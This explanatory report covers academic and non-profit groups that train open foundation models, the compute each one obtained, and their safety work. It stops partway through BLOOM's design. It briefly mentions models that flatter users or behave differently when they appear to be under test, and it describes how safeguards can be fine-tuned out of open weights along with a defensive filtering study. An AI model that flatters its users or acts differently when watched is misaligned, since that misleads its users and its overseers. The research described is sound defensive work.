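# University and non-profit collaborations that train open foundation models, and how they obtain compute

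## Why universities and non-profits pool compute to train large models

A foundation model is a large AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Most are language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies make nearly all of the prominent ones and usually keep the training data and code private. Since 2020, groups of universities, non-profits and public computing centres have worked together to train such models in the open. Many of them say they want the models to be safe and aligned, meaning that a model pursues what its developers or users intend and acts within stated values. None of these groups could pay for the computing power ("compute") alone, so each had to win it in a competition, persuade a government or company to give it to them, or find a funder to pay for it.

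### What a training run takes

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. This process adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A model's size refers to its number of parameters. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or refuse requests. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and behave as intended.

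Pretraining usually takes most of the compute. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model pretrained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned for chat on another 14.8 billion, a little over 1% as many.

Computing centres count usage in GPU-hours, one graphics processor (the chip that does the training) running for one hour. Chips differ a lot in speed, so comparisons between projects need a unit that does not depend on the chip. That unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and a simple rule estimates how many of them a training run needs:

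training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six in the rule is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to change the parameters afterwards takes four more. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies the rule to INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, and gets 6 × 10²² FLOP.

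Now an invented example. Suppose a supercomputing centre gives a project one million hours on Nvidia's A100, a widely used data-centre chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second (312 TFLOP/s). No real run reaches the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. When Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, timed models in off-the-shelf settings, estimates that assumed peak speed turned out too optimistic by a factor of six. A well-tuned run might manage 40%. Then:

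- 1,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP
- 4.5 × 10²³ ÷ (6 × 70 billion parameters) ≈ 1.1 trillion tokens

A million A100-hours is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, almost exactly the size of the Covenant run. That training would take six weeks on a thousand A100s and more than 28 years on four.

Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that reserving a cloud server with eight A100s for five years costs about 650,000 dollars, or roughly 1.90 dollars per GPU-hour. At that rate, the example training run would cost about 1.9 million dollars, excluding trial runs, failed runs and staff. Short rentals normally cost more per hour. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that leading US research universities spend a median of 6.1 million dollars a year on computing research in the states that a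 federal programme singles out because they win less research money, and 14.9 million in the other states. The example run would take nearly a third of the smaller sum and an eighth of the larger.

### Why scattered machines do not add up

Ten universities with a hundred GPUs each do not have a thousand-GPU cluster. The reason is communication.

A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, and the larger version of the A100 chip holds 80 gigabytes. Training also needs memory for the pending changes to each parameter and for other running values. Engineers therefore split one copy of the model across many chips, then run many copies side by side on different text. After each step, the copies have to share the changes they have computed and apply the same update, or their parameters will diverge. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy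 nightmare — yet* describes chips updating each other several times a second.

Chips inside a single server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and servers in a data centre exchange tens of gigabytes per second with each other. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, calculate that one exchange would take tens of minutes on a home connection that uploads a few hundred megabits per second, while a whole training step in a data centre takes less than a second. Epoch AI estimates that training a model of 671 billion parameters with ordinary methods at typical home upload speeds would take 5,000 years.

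Failures make it worse, because a step cannot finish until every chip has done its part, so one dead machine stops the run. According to Avraham and colleagues, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. Meta could swap the faulty part and restart from a saved copy because it controlled the whole cluster. No one has that control over machines on ten campuses, each with its own queue and administrators.

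Avraham and colleagues have some reason to dwell on the drawbacks of the single data centre, since they work for Pluralis Research, a company that is building an alternative. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), which looks at the subject from a regulatory angle, also reports that developers have trained large language models in one big data centre full of tightly connected GPUs.

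### How far academic compute falls short

Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and academia produced none, according to a count by Epoch AI that Allen and Taufer cite. The United Nations University puts industry's share for 2025 above 90%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) names unequal access to compute as a main cause of the divide in AI research and development.

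The amount of compute ordinary researchers have is harder to establish. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most recent large attempt in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. They collected 5,889 foundation-model papers that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, then surveyed 229 first authors from 118 institutions about 312 papers. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, but a few very large projects raised the mean to 46. Academia and industry looked similar in GPU count, but industry dominated the high end in processing speed, presumably because it has newer and faster chips.

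Those numbers call for some caution. The team recruited through university mailing lists and social media, and academics outnumbered industry authors by about seven to one. Only about a sixth of the papers stated how many GPUs they used. Where the team could compare a paper with its author's answer, 46% of authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated. A sample of accepted papers also leaves out the projects one would most like to count, those that researchers dropped because they lacked chips.

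In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 people at 35 institutions about their access to compute. Respondents could typically use one to eight GPUs for days at a time. Of these respondents, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not run a job across more than one server. The sample was small and recruited by word of mouth and on Twitter, but Allen and Taufer were still relying on it in late 2026.

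However, in an older survey of more than four hundred AI researchers by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, more respondents named talent than compute as a constraint. Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers.

These findings are more compatible than they seem, because most AI research does not involve pretraining. Only 13% of the papers in Hao and colleagues' collection concentrated on it, and those used significantly more GPUs than the rest. Someone who fine-tunes an existing model can do good work on four chips and may well need a collaborator more than additional compute. Small-scale pretraining is also feasible, since Khandelwal and colleagues showed that four A100s could reproduce a one-billion-parameter model in 18 days. The same chips would need 170 days for a model of about 7 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter model would be infeasible.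 The case for pooling compute therefore rests on questions that researchers can answer only with a full-size training run, and it holds even if the average academic is not short of compute.

### Five routes to compute

Two of the routes to compute use public supercomputers, which governments fund and which mostly serve fields such as physics and climate science. In 2022, BLOOM became the first language model of its size to be trained on one.

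Researchers normally get time at a computing centre through a competitive allocation. They write a proposal, reviewers rank it against others, and the centre grants a fixed amount of time for a set period. Allen and Taufer describe how the American ACCESS programme handles requests ranging from small ones, which are approved quickly, to large ones, which go through competitive review. Applicants must provide a scientific case and a plan for the data and computing, then submit reports afterwards. Allen and Taufer's main complaint is that this work comes before any research begins, and that universities with grant-writing staff can handle it more easily. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three quarters of the computing time on the US national systems. Fixed allocations also suit model training rather badly, because a run that goes wrong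 uses up hours that the centre has not promised to replace.

A government or the head of a national centre can instead decide that a model is a priority and reserve computing time for it. Such an allocation can be much larger than a review panel would grant, and can come sooner. In return, the state tends to want results by a set date and a model that serves its purpose, for instance one that handles the national languages or reduces dependence on foreign suppliers. The project then depends on later leaders keeping it a priority.

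Companies and wealthy backers donate hardware or cloud credit. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) notes that public clouds can meet the needs of leading research but tend to be too expensive for it. Donated credit covers that expense until it runs out. Donors usually ask for less paperwork than public bodies do, but they may expect publicity or software that runs well on their chips, and they can stop giving.

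A grant-funded cluster gives the collaboration its own machine, or a long lease on one. Owning is cheap over time. Khandelwal and colleagues priced an eight-A100 server at under 200,000 dollars, less than a third of the cost of a five-year cloud reservation. The group can also decide what to run and when. In return, it has to promise specific results, provide the staff and electricity to run the machine, and often share it. According to Allen and Taufer, some funders want the institution to commit money, facilities or people before they make any award, and deadlines can be short. The US Department of Energy opened a 293-million-dollar call for AI in science in March 2026, with first-phase applications due about six weeks later, which favours groups that already have partners.

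The remaining route is volunteers' own machines, joined over the internet. It has become less far-fetched than the 5,000-year figure suggests, because engineers have found ways to compress what machines send and to let them work longer between exchanges. The current example is Pluralis-8B, which Avraham and colleagues trained between 14 May and 23 June 2026. It has 8.6 billion parameters and read 500 billion tokens. Over the 40 days 330 outside machines took part, mostly with consumer graphics cards, though only about 60 at any one time. Pluralis kept another 44 or so running itself, going by its description of the set-up, and reserved the first and last parts of the model for them. The run took 3.08 × 10²² FLOP, about a fifteenth of the million-hour example. (The rule of six gives 2.6 × 10²², so it comes out somewhat low here.)

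"Volunteers" in internet training runs may need more than a home computer, and they tend to want payment or a share in the result. Pluralis required 80 gigabytes of memory, far more than most home computers have. The Covenant run expected each participant to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, and rewarded those who did. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest internet runs had used about a thousandth of the compute that went into the biggest commercial models. Internet runs were growing faster, but Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up this decade.

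### Three meanings of "democratisation"

Nearly all of these projects say they democratise AI. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined how papers in the field use the word and found that 75% never state the purpose of democratising. Those that do mostly mean wider access and use.

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four things people have in mind: democratising the use of AI, its development, its profits and its governance. Profits matter little to most universities and non-profits. That leaves three meanings that collaborations regularly mix:

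- access to finished models, so that anyone can download and run one;
- access to compute, so that more people can train or study models themselves;
- a say in what gets built, on what data and under which rules.

A project can deliver one of these without the others. A company that publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters) gives people the model but no say in the next one. A national computing programme can share computing time widely while a small committee decides who gets it. Pluralis let strangers contribute to its training run, but it trained the first 5,000 steps on its own machines, so the design and data were settled before any outsider joined. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues argue in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) that democratising AI requires the last of these, democratic governance, above all for decisions that affect society at large. Seger and colleagues similarly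 warn against equating democratisation with accessibility, partly because the goals can conflict. For example, releasing a model to everyone removes any later chance for the public to decide against its release.

### The safety argument

The argument that these collaborations make AI safer starts from the premise that outsiders can see little of how companies train their models. UNU reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as training code, dataset sizes and training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* finds that the laboratories making the most capable models no longer report parameter counts, though outsiders can still estimate training compute, which keeps rising.

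With only a model's open weights, a researcher can test how the finished model behaves but has little evidence of where the behaviour came from. For example, a model might flatter its users, or behave differently when it appears to be under test. To find out whether that came from certain pretraining documents or from post-training, the researcher needs the training data, the order in which it was used, and copies of the model saved during training. Fully open projects publish these or the means to rebuild them.

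Sometimes the only convincing test is to train a model again with one thing changed, which requires compute. Khandelwal and colleagues give an example from computer vision. Researchers first attributed the success of CLIP, a model that links images and text, to its training objective. Controlled experiments showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought, but not until three years after the model came out.

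A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt the conclusion for three reasons. Findings from a consortium's model may not hold for commercial models trained with far more compute. Somebody also has to do the safety research once the materials are public, and a project that has spent its whole compute allocation on pretraining may have none left for it. Finally, people can use the published weights to train the safeguards out of the model.

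## EleutherAI and LAION: volunteer groups on donated compute

EleutherAI and LAION both started as online volunteer groups and trained their models on computing power that others paid for. EleutherAI works mostly on language models. LAION, a German non-profit whose name stands for Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, is best known for data and models that link images with text. Their histories help answer two of the sceptic's doubts: whether anyone does safety research once the materials are public, and whether a group that relies on donated compute has any left for that research.

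### From borrowed TPUs to GPT-NeoX-20B

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as a chat server on Discord. They wanted to reproduce GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI let outsiders use only through its own service. EleutherAI later wrote in a retrospective on its first year that "we didn't actually expect to get very far". Leahy had worked on reproducing an earlier OpenAI model and still had access to many TPUs, Google's AI chips, through the TPU Research Cloud, a Google programme that lends them to researchers.

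OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so the volunteers assembled their own, a collection of more than 800 gigabytes from 22 sources that they called the Pile. They then used the TPUs to train two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They thought of these as practice and left them on their hard drives for months before releasing them in March 2021. The amount of public interest surprised them. They used their spare TPUs to train a larger model, GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and came out that June. They reported that it performed about as well as the GPT-3 version of similar size.

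It's unclear what Google gained from this. The retrospective mentions no conditions. GPT-J did come with new open code for training models on TPUs with JAX, a Google programming library. The volunteers wrote the code after months of complaining about TensorFlow, an older Google library.

In January 2021, the cloud computing company CoreWeave promised EleutherAI enough GPUs to train a model the size of GPT-3. In return, EleutherAI would prominently thank the company, make a compressed version of the model that was easier to run, and publish the weights for anyone to use. Neither side paid the other. Stella Biderman, who announced the deal to the other volunteers, told them that CoreWeave liked open-source code and the idea of breaking the monopoly of Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer.

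A global chip shortage then delayed the hardware, and training did not start until late 2021. The group trained GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model about a ninth the size of GPT-3, on a cluster of twelve servers with a total of 96 A100s.

*GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reports that each chip sustained 117 trillion operations per second, or 37.5% of its peak, close to the 40% in the earlier million-hour example. EleutherAI's retrospective puts the training text at 400 billion tokens, though the paper's settings imply somewhat more. With 400 billion tokens, the rule of six gives 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, or about 114,000 A100-hours. At $1.90 per hour, the price of a long cloud reservation, the compute CoreWeave donated for the final run was worth a little over $200,000.

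The group had planned to stop after one pass through the Pile, about 300 billion tokens, but the model was still improving and the cluster had no fixed allocation, so they let it run into January. On a public supercomputer they would probably have had to apply for more time. The informality also caused problems. According to EleutherAI's second retrospective, the volunteers had forgotten to plan for storing checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training. They had to move the files by hand, and more than once they forgot and the run crashed.

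Donated compute did not cover every research expense. Black and colleagues tested their own model with and without worked examples in the prompt, but could not afford to run GPT-3 with the examples through OpenAI's service.

CoreWeave also benefited from supporting EleutherAI. With a partner, it launched a paid service for running language models, which offered GPT-NeoX-20B a week before EleutherAI released the weights. An engineer who came in to help with the cluster's networking went on to build that service. CoreWeave continued to support EleutherAI, supplying GPUs for some of its tests in 2023 and for its safety research in 2025.

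### The case for releasing it

Black and colleagues argue for publishing the model on safety grounds. They say that many properties of large models do not exist in small ones, so researchers outside a few companies had no way to study them. They also argue that keeping weights private does little to prevent misuse, because the governments and companies that can afford to train such models are also the most able to do large-scale harm with them. They point to papers on the limits and ethics of language models that earlier public releases had made possible.

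I would call the first half of this argument stronger than the second.

The claim about misuse is only about who is most dangerous, and it leaves open how much harm everyone else could do with a more capable model. The claim about research is also open to question, because EleutherAI offered GPT-NeoX-20B's partly trained checkpoints to anyone who asked and had received no serious requests by early 2023.

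Meanwhile, volunteers were leaving. Leahy co-founded Conjecture, an alignment company. Gao and Ben Wang, who had worked on GPT-J, went to OpenAI. Stability AI, best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, hired most of the people with image-generation experience. Biderman concluded that EleutherAI was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free. She spent the summer of 2022 planning a proper organisation, and in early 2023 EleutherAI incorporated as a non-profit research institute. The Decoder reported in *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* that 20 researchers could now work for it full time.

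EleutherAI's purpose also changed. GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest freely available language model when it came out in February 2022, but by the end of the year it was tied for sixth-largest. With others now supplying open models, EleutherAI could focus on studying them.

### Pythia

Stability AI supported EleutherAI's reorganisation and supplied the compute to train the group's main product, a family of models called Pythia. The company also benefited from the relationship. Many of EleutherAI's image specialists had already joined it, and at least one of Pythia's authors worked there.

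In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a version without near-duplicates, which makes 16 models. The models in each set were trained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens, in the same order. The team saved 154 checkpoints of each model: one before training, ten in the first 512 steps, and the rest at regular intervals. They also published a tool that rebuilds the exact batch of text for any training step.

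Two Pythia models from the same set differ in size and very little else, so researchers can use them to study how size affects behavior. In an ordinary collection of open models, the training data usually differ as well, so a researcher who finds that the larger model behaves worse can't tell whether size is the reason. Researchers can also compare checkpoints of a single Pythia model, which differ only in the text it was trained on between them, and anyone can look up that text.

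Training the whole family took fairly little compute, about 9 × 10²² FLOP at six FLOP per parameter per training token. That is nearly twice as much as GPT-NeoX-20B took and a fifth of the compute in the million-hour example.

In one experiment on gender bias, the team went back to a checkpoint 7% before the end of training, replaced masculine pronouns in the remaining text with feminine ones, and trained again from there. Bias fell at all four model sizes they tried. On a test of whether a model matches pronouns to occupations by stereotype, the 6.9-billion-parameter version went from favouring the stereotype to going against it, with only a slight loss in general language ability. The tests were not designed for this kind of model, and one gave noisy results, but the experiment changed only the pronouns and had a control.

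The team also studied memorisation, where a model repeats its training text word for word. This is a safety problem when the text contains personal information. The team gave the models 32 tokens from the training data and counted a sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. A text's position in the training order made almost no difference to whether it was memorised, although the team had expected models to memorise more of the later text. Developers therefore can't protect sensitive text by moving it to the beginning.

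*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) used Pythia to test whether a developer can predict what a large model will memorise by training a small one first. The 12-billion-parameter model memorised about 96% of the sequences that the 70-million-parameter model did, but these were only 20% of all the sequences the larger model memorised. The 1.4-billion-parameter model memorised 55% of the larger model's sequences, and even the 6.9-billion-parameter model left out a fifth of them. A small trial run can therefore confirm that a larger model will memorise text it shouldn't, but it can't rule this out.

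Checking the large model partway through training worked little better. About 16% of the way through, the 12-billion-parameter model had memorised only half of the sequences it would eventually memorise from that early text. The figure passed 90% only at the last checkpoint tested before the end, when training had used about 86% of the compute.

This may be too pessimistic. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) tracks individual tokens instead of testing whether a model gets all 32 right. By that measure, a large part of memorisation happens in the first 20,000 of about 143,000 training steps, and it becomes predictable much earlier. Researchers were still using Pythia's checkpoints more than three years after their release, which is a better record than GPT-NeoX-20B had.

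The Pythia team also tested whether models do better on questions about subjects that appear more often in the training text. Models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to show this pattern about 45% of the way through training, but smaller models mostly did not. Because the effect was largely missing below a certain size, the result gives some reason to doubt that findings from research models carry over to commercial ones. It also suggests that developers might make models safer by removing a subject from the training text, since this might remove the model's knowledge of it.

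### Deep Ignorance

People can train the safeguards out of a model whose weights are published, and this takes little further training when developers added the safeguards only in post-training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would be harder to change if it had never learned biology that could be relevant to weapons. The team came from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that researches and tests AI risks) and the University of Oxford.

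The researchers used a public multiple-choice test, WMDP-Bio, instead of working with truly dangerous information. Its questions cover harmless knowledge that tends to go along with the dangerous kind. To filter the training text, the researchers first searched it for keywords. In one version of the filter, a small language model then reviewed the flagged documents from the last phase of training and put back the harmless ones. The stricter version removed everything flagged, which came to 8.42% of documents in the main phase. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute of a training run.

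The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and one on the unfiltered text. All had the same design as the Pythia model of that size and were trained on 550 billion tokens. Training each one took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly half as much as GPT-NeoX-20B.

The filtered models did much worse on the biology test but no worse on unrelated tests. Their biology scores stayed low through further training on the filtered subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The best post-training safeguards the team compared failed after less than a tenth as much training.

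O'Brien and colleagues are frank about the limits:

- The models are small, handle only text, have had no training to follow instructions, and are weaker than other open models of their size.
- The team tested one subject, with multiple-choice questions, and a more skilled attacker might do better than they did.
- A filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody supplies it in the prompt.
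- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to misuse.

They also say that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They hope that good training material on a truly dangerous subject would be hard to get. The test's makers reported spending over $200,000 on their harmless substitute. But nobody has measured how much the difficulty of getting such material would slow an attacker.

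Even so, this kind of safety research needs pretraining compute, because the safeguard goes in before the model exists. CoreWeave donated GPUs for developing the filters, the company Prime Intellect helped with hardware faults during pretraining, and the team used Isambard, a British public supercomputer, to run its attacks. The paper does not thank Stability AI, which had made Pythia possible. EleutherAI no longer depends on any single donor, but O'Brien and colleagues still cite money as a reason for stopping training when they did.

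In 2026 EleutherAI describes itself as an institute with 15 full- and part-time staff, fewer than the 20 full-time researchers it had in 2023, and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. It still does much of its work in public on Discord. Its projects include openly licensed training data, a mentoring programme for new researchers, and safeguards that still work after users retrain an open model. It also runs a programme with FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, on making open-weight models safer during pretraining. According to its research pages, EleutherAI also studies whether a model's answers reflect information it has learned or the responses that training rewarded.

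### LAION-5B and OpenCLIP

LAION mainly aimed to reproduce CLIP, OpenAI's model linking images and text. OpenAI had trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs, which it kept private. *LAION-5B* (2022) presents a public substitute with 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English.

The volunteers started from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and collected links to images and their captions. Many captions on the web have little to do with the picture, so LAION used CLIP, the OpenAI model that this data would help replace, to score how well each pair matched and dropped the poor matches. LAION also published automatic scores for watermarks, sexual content and toxic content so users could filter the data further. The dataset holds only links and text, so anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original sites.

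LAION and its partners then trained open versions of CLIP, called OpenCLIP. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, used up to 1,520 A100s at a time, almost sixteen times as many as EleutherAI had for GPT-NeoX-20B. They did most of the training on JUWELS Booster, a public supercomputer at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, and some on Stability AI's cluster at Amazon. Two of the lead authors, Mehdi Cherti and Jenia Jitsev, belonged to both LAION and the Jülich centre, which probably explains how a volunteer group came to use a national machine. Stability AI had its own interest in LAION's work because Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION's data.

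OpenCLIP nearly matched OpenAI's CLIP on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising what is in a photograph, scoring 75.2% to CLIP's 75.5% with the same design. A larger OpenCLIP model reached 78.0%. OpenCLIP was better at finding the right image for a caption, scoring 71.1% to CLIP's 61.1%.

As the models grew, OpenAI's models improved faster at recognising objects, while LAION's improved faster at finding images. Cherti and colleagues had used the same model designs as OpenAI and largely the same training methods, so they suspect that differences in the training data explain this, but they could not confirm it without OpenAI's dataset. They also lacked the compute to test their two largest designs as thoroughly as the rest. LAION later shared an award of computing time on the US supercomputer Summit with EleutherAI, and petitioned for an international supercomputer for open AI research.

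### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. LAION took down LAION-5B and the smaller LAION-400M, citing "an abundance of caution".

In its reply, LAION (2023) pointed out that its datasets contain links to the public web, not images, and that it had developed and published rigorous filters. Both points are fair but offer a limited defense, because people use the dataset by downloading what it links to, and the filters had missed the material.

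About one in 1.8 million links was suspected of leading to abuse images. Nobody could have found them by hand, since looking at every image for one second would take one person 185 years. Automatic filters that judge an image by its appearance will also miss some. The Stanford researchers relied partly on hashes, short codes computed from a file that can identify a known image without anyone viewing it. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes for confirmed abuse images.

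LAION used such lists to clean its dataset. On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) released the result, Re-LAION-5B, after working with the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, the Canadian Center for Child Protection and the Stanford group. The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images* reported that 2,236 links had matched the partners' lists, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report. Many of the links were probably dead by then. The new dataset has 5.5 billion pairs and comes in two versions, one of which also excludes more of the other sexual content.

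The volunteers' first attempt to vet data at this scale failed. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) quotes LAION's defence of its record, which is that it removes illegal content as soon as it learns of it. That policy relies on someone finding the content, and in this case outsiders found it more than a year after publication. The second attempt went much better, more because of access to specialists than compute. The Deep Ignorance team likewise built its filter from material that experts had already labelled.

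The Stanford group could check LAION-5B because it was public, which outsiders cannot do with OpenAI's private collection. But public release also meant that LAION could not recall the copies people had already made. It could only publish the information they would need to clean those copies themselves.

The new version also could not fix models already trained on the original data. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, praised the new version but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". ABC News reported in *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* that an older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had named as the most popular model for making explicit images, was still easy to download that week until the company Runway ML took it down.

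## BigScience and BLOOM: a thousand researchers on a French public supercomputer

BigScience was a research workshop that ran for a year from May 2021 and trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. Like EleutherAI, it relied mostly on volunteers, but it trained its model on a public machine, the French supercomputer Jean Zay. Using Jean Zay gave it a fixed amount of computing time and a deadline, so it had to settle the model's design in advance. The organisers also wanted people from many countries and disciplines to share in the decisions.

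### What the "5 million hours" counted

The project grew out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf, Stéphane Requena and Pierre-François Lavallée. Wolf is a co-founder of Hugging Face, a Franco-American company that develops and hosts open AI tools and models. Requena worked for GENCI, the public body that owns the Jean Zay supercomputer, and Lavallée for IDRIS, the national computing centre that runs it. According to the organisers' own account, *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), the three began by discussing what a machine with nearly 2,700 GPUs could offer AI research. They soon settled on a language model with around 100 billion parameters.

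The group applied for computing time in February 2021, and GENCI granted it. BigScience's *Founding members* lists GENCI, which owns the machine, and IDRIS, which operates it, among the organisations that helped write the application. Both had backed the project from the start, which most applicants for a competitive allocation can't count on.

Sources differ on how much computing time was involved. According to BigScience's timeline, the group applied for 5 million GPU-hours. CNRS, the French national research organisation that IDRIS belongs to, gave 5 million hours as the figure for the training itself when it announced the finished model in *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*. GENCI used the same wording. But *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) puts the final run at 1,082,990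 GPU-hours, and GENCI later gave the same number in *Bloom* (2022).

The 5 million was therefore the request for the whole project. Luccioni and colleagues count 3.46 million GPU-hours, including every trial run and test. Of these, 2.2 million were on V100s, an older Nvidia chip, and 1.24 million were on A100s.

A difference between chips may explain the gap. The application presumably counted V100-hours, because Jean Zay didn't receive the A100s that trained BLOOM until an extension in early 2022, a year later. An A100 has about two and a half times the peak speed of a V100, so the whole project used the equivalent of 5.3 million V100-hours, close to what it had asked for. But CNRS doesn't mention a conversion, and even with one, the final run alone would come to only 2.7 million V100-hours.

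Five million GPU-hours is about a fifth of what 2,700 GPUs can deliver in a year, a very large share for one project on a machine that served more than a thousand projects by late 2022.

### How the volunteers made decisions

Once more than 200 people had joined, BigScience organised itself as a workshop, which seemed the most inclusive and flexible structure. The number of working groups grew from a proposed ten to 30. Some built the model and its training data, while others worked on evaluation, law, ethics or the project's carbon emissions. Anyone could join several groups or start a new one.

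Groups decided by consensus and had to address the concerns of everyone who was directly affected or had relevant expertise before going ahead. The chairs held regular calls to keep one another informed, but most discussion took place in writing so that people in different time zones could follow it. Akiki and colleagues found that live meetings still worked better for anything subtle but were hard to hold with participants on every continent.

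Few people contributed to BigScience's ethical charter until there was a draft to argue about. The organisers then put the final version to participants as a questionnaire, which reached people who had no time for ethical discussions but left less room to debate individual points.

The groups also had to reach consensus on time, because their computing time was available only for a set period and the training text had to be ready by a certain date. They therefore did much of the data work in parallel, although ideally they would have agreed on rules for handling data, then looked for sources, then prepared and analysed the text. When a deadline required a decision and the groups had not agreed, Hugging Face often assigned its own staff to the problem. It also supplied two programme managers, one full-time and one part-time. Akiki and colleagues say it is "far from certain" that the project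 would have achieved what it did without those resources.

### ROOTS

LAION had gathered its data from the web and filtered it automatically, but BigScience wanted people to choose the sources. Its main paper, *BLOOM* (2024), points out that automatic filters can remove more than their makers intend. For example, one list of blocked words meant to remove pornography also suppressed LGBTQ+ text and African American English.

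The result was ROOTS, which holds 1.6 terabytes of text from 498 datasets in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023, *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*). The organisers started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and invited fluent speakers to help. On the advice of language communities, they then expanded the list from Swahili to the Niger-Congo languages, and from Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. After that, any three fluent speakers could add a language if they committed to selecting its sources and guiding how the project processed them. Speakers also set the filters for their own language, which were meant to keep any text "written by humans for humans" whatever its content.

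The data governance group had a larger ambition. It designed an international network in which the people and institutions with rights over text would sign agreements with whoever hosted it, specifying what others could use it for. There was no time to set this up before training, so the project adopted parts of it:

- It asked some providers for explicit permission, including the newspaper *Le Monde*.
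- It kept the sources separate until the last stages of processing, so that it could trace each one and treat it on its own terms.
- It published only the parts that licences, privacy risks and agreements with providers allowed, which came to 223 of the 498 datasets. Researchers could apply to study the rest.

More than half of BLOOM's datasets were not available for direct download, so CNRS was generous in calling it the largest multilingual model trained "100% openly and transparently". The project withheld them out of respect for other people's rights, and a collaboration that asks permission to use data will sometimes get it only for limited uses.

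The hand-picked sources did not contain enough text for a model of BLOOM's size, so 38% of ROOTS came from OSCAR, a filtered copy of Common Crawl, the web archive that LAION also used. The team judged that OSCAR posed the greatest privacy risk and removed personal details such as social security numbers from it.

The 46 languages also have very unequal shares of ROOTS. English makes up about 30% of the text. Nearly half of the languages come from sub-Saharan Africa, but together they account for 0.4 gigabytes, or about 0.03%. Chitumbuka, the smallest, has 170 kilobytes, less than a typical novel.

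### Designing a model for a million A100-hours

*What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains how the design group chose the model. IDRIS had reserved 52 servers, each with eight A100 GPUs, for 18 weeks. Four servers were set aside as spares, which left 1,161,216 GPU-hours. The group assumed that each GPU would do 100 trillion useful operations per second, subtracted a safety margin of nearly a tenth, and estimated a compute budget of about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

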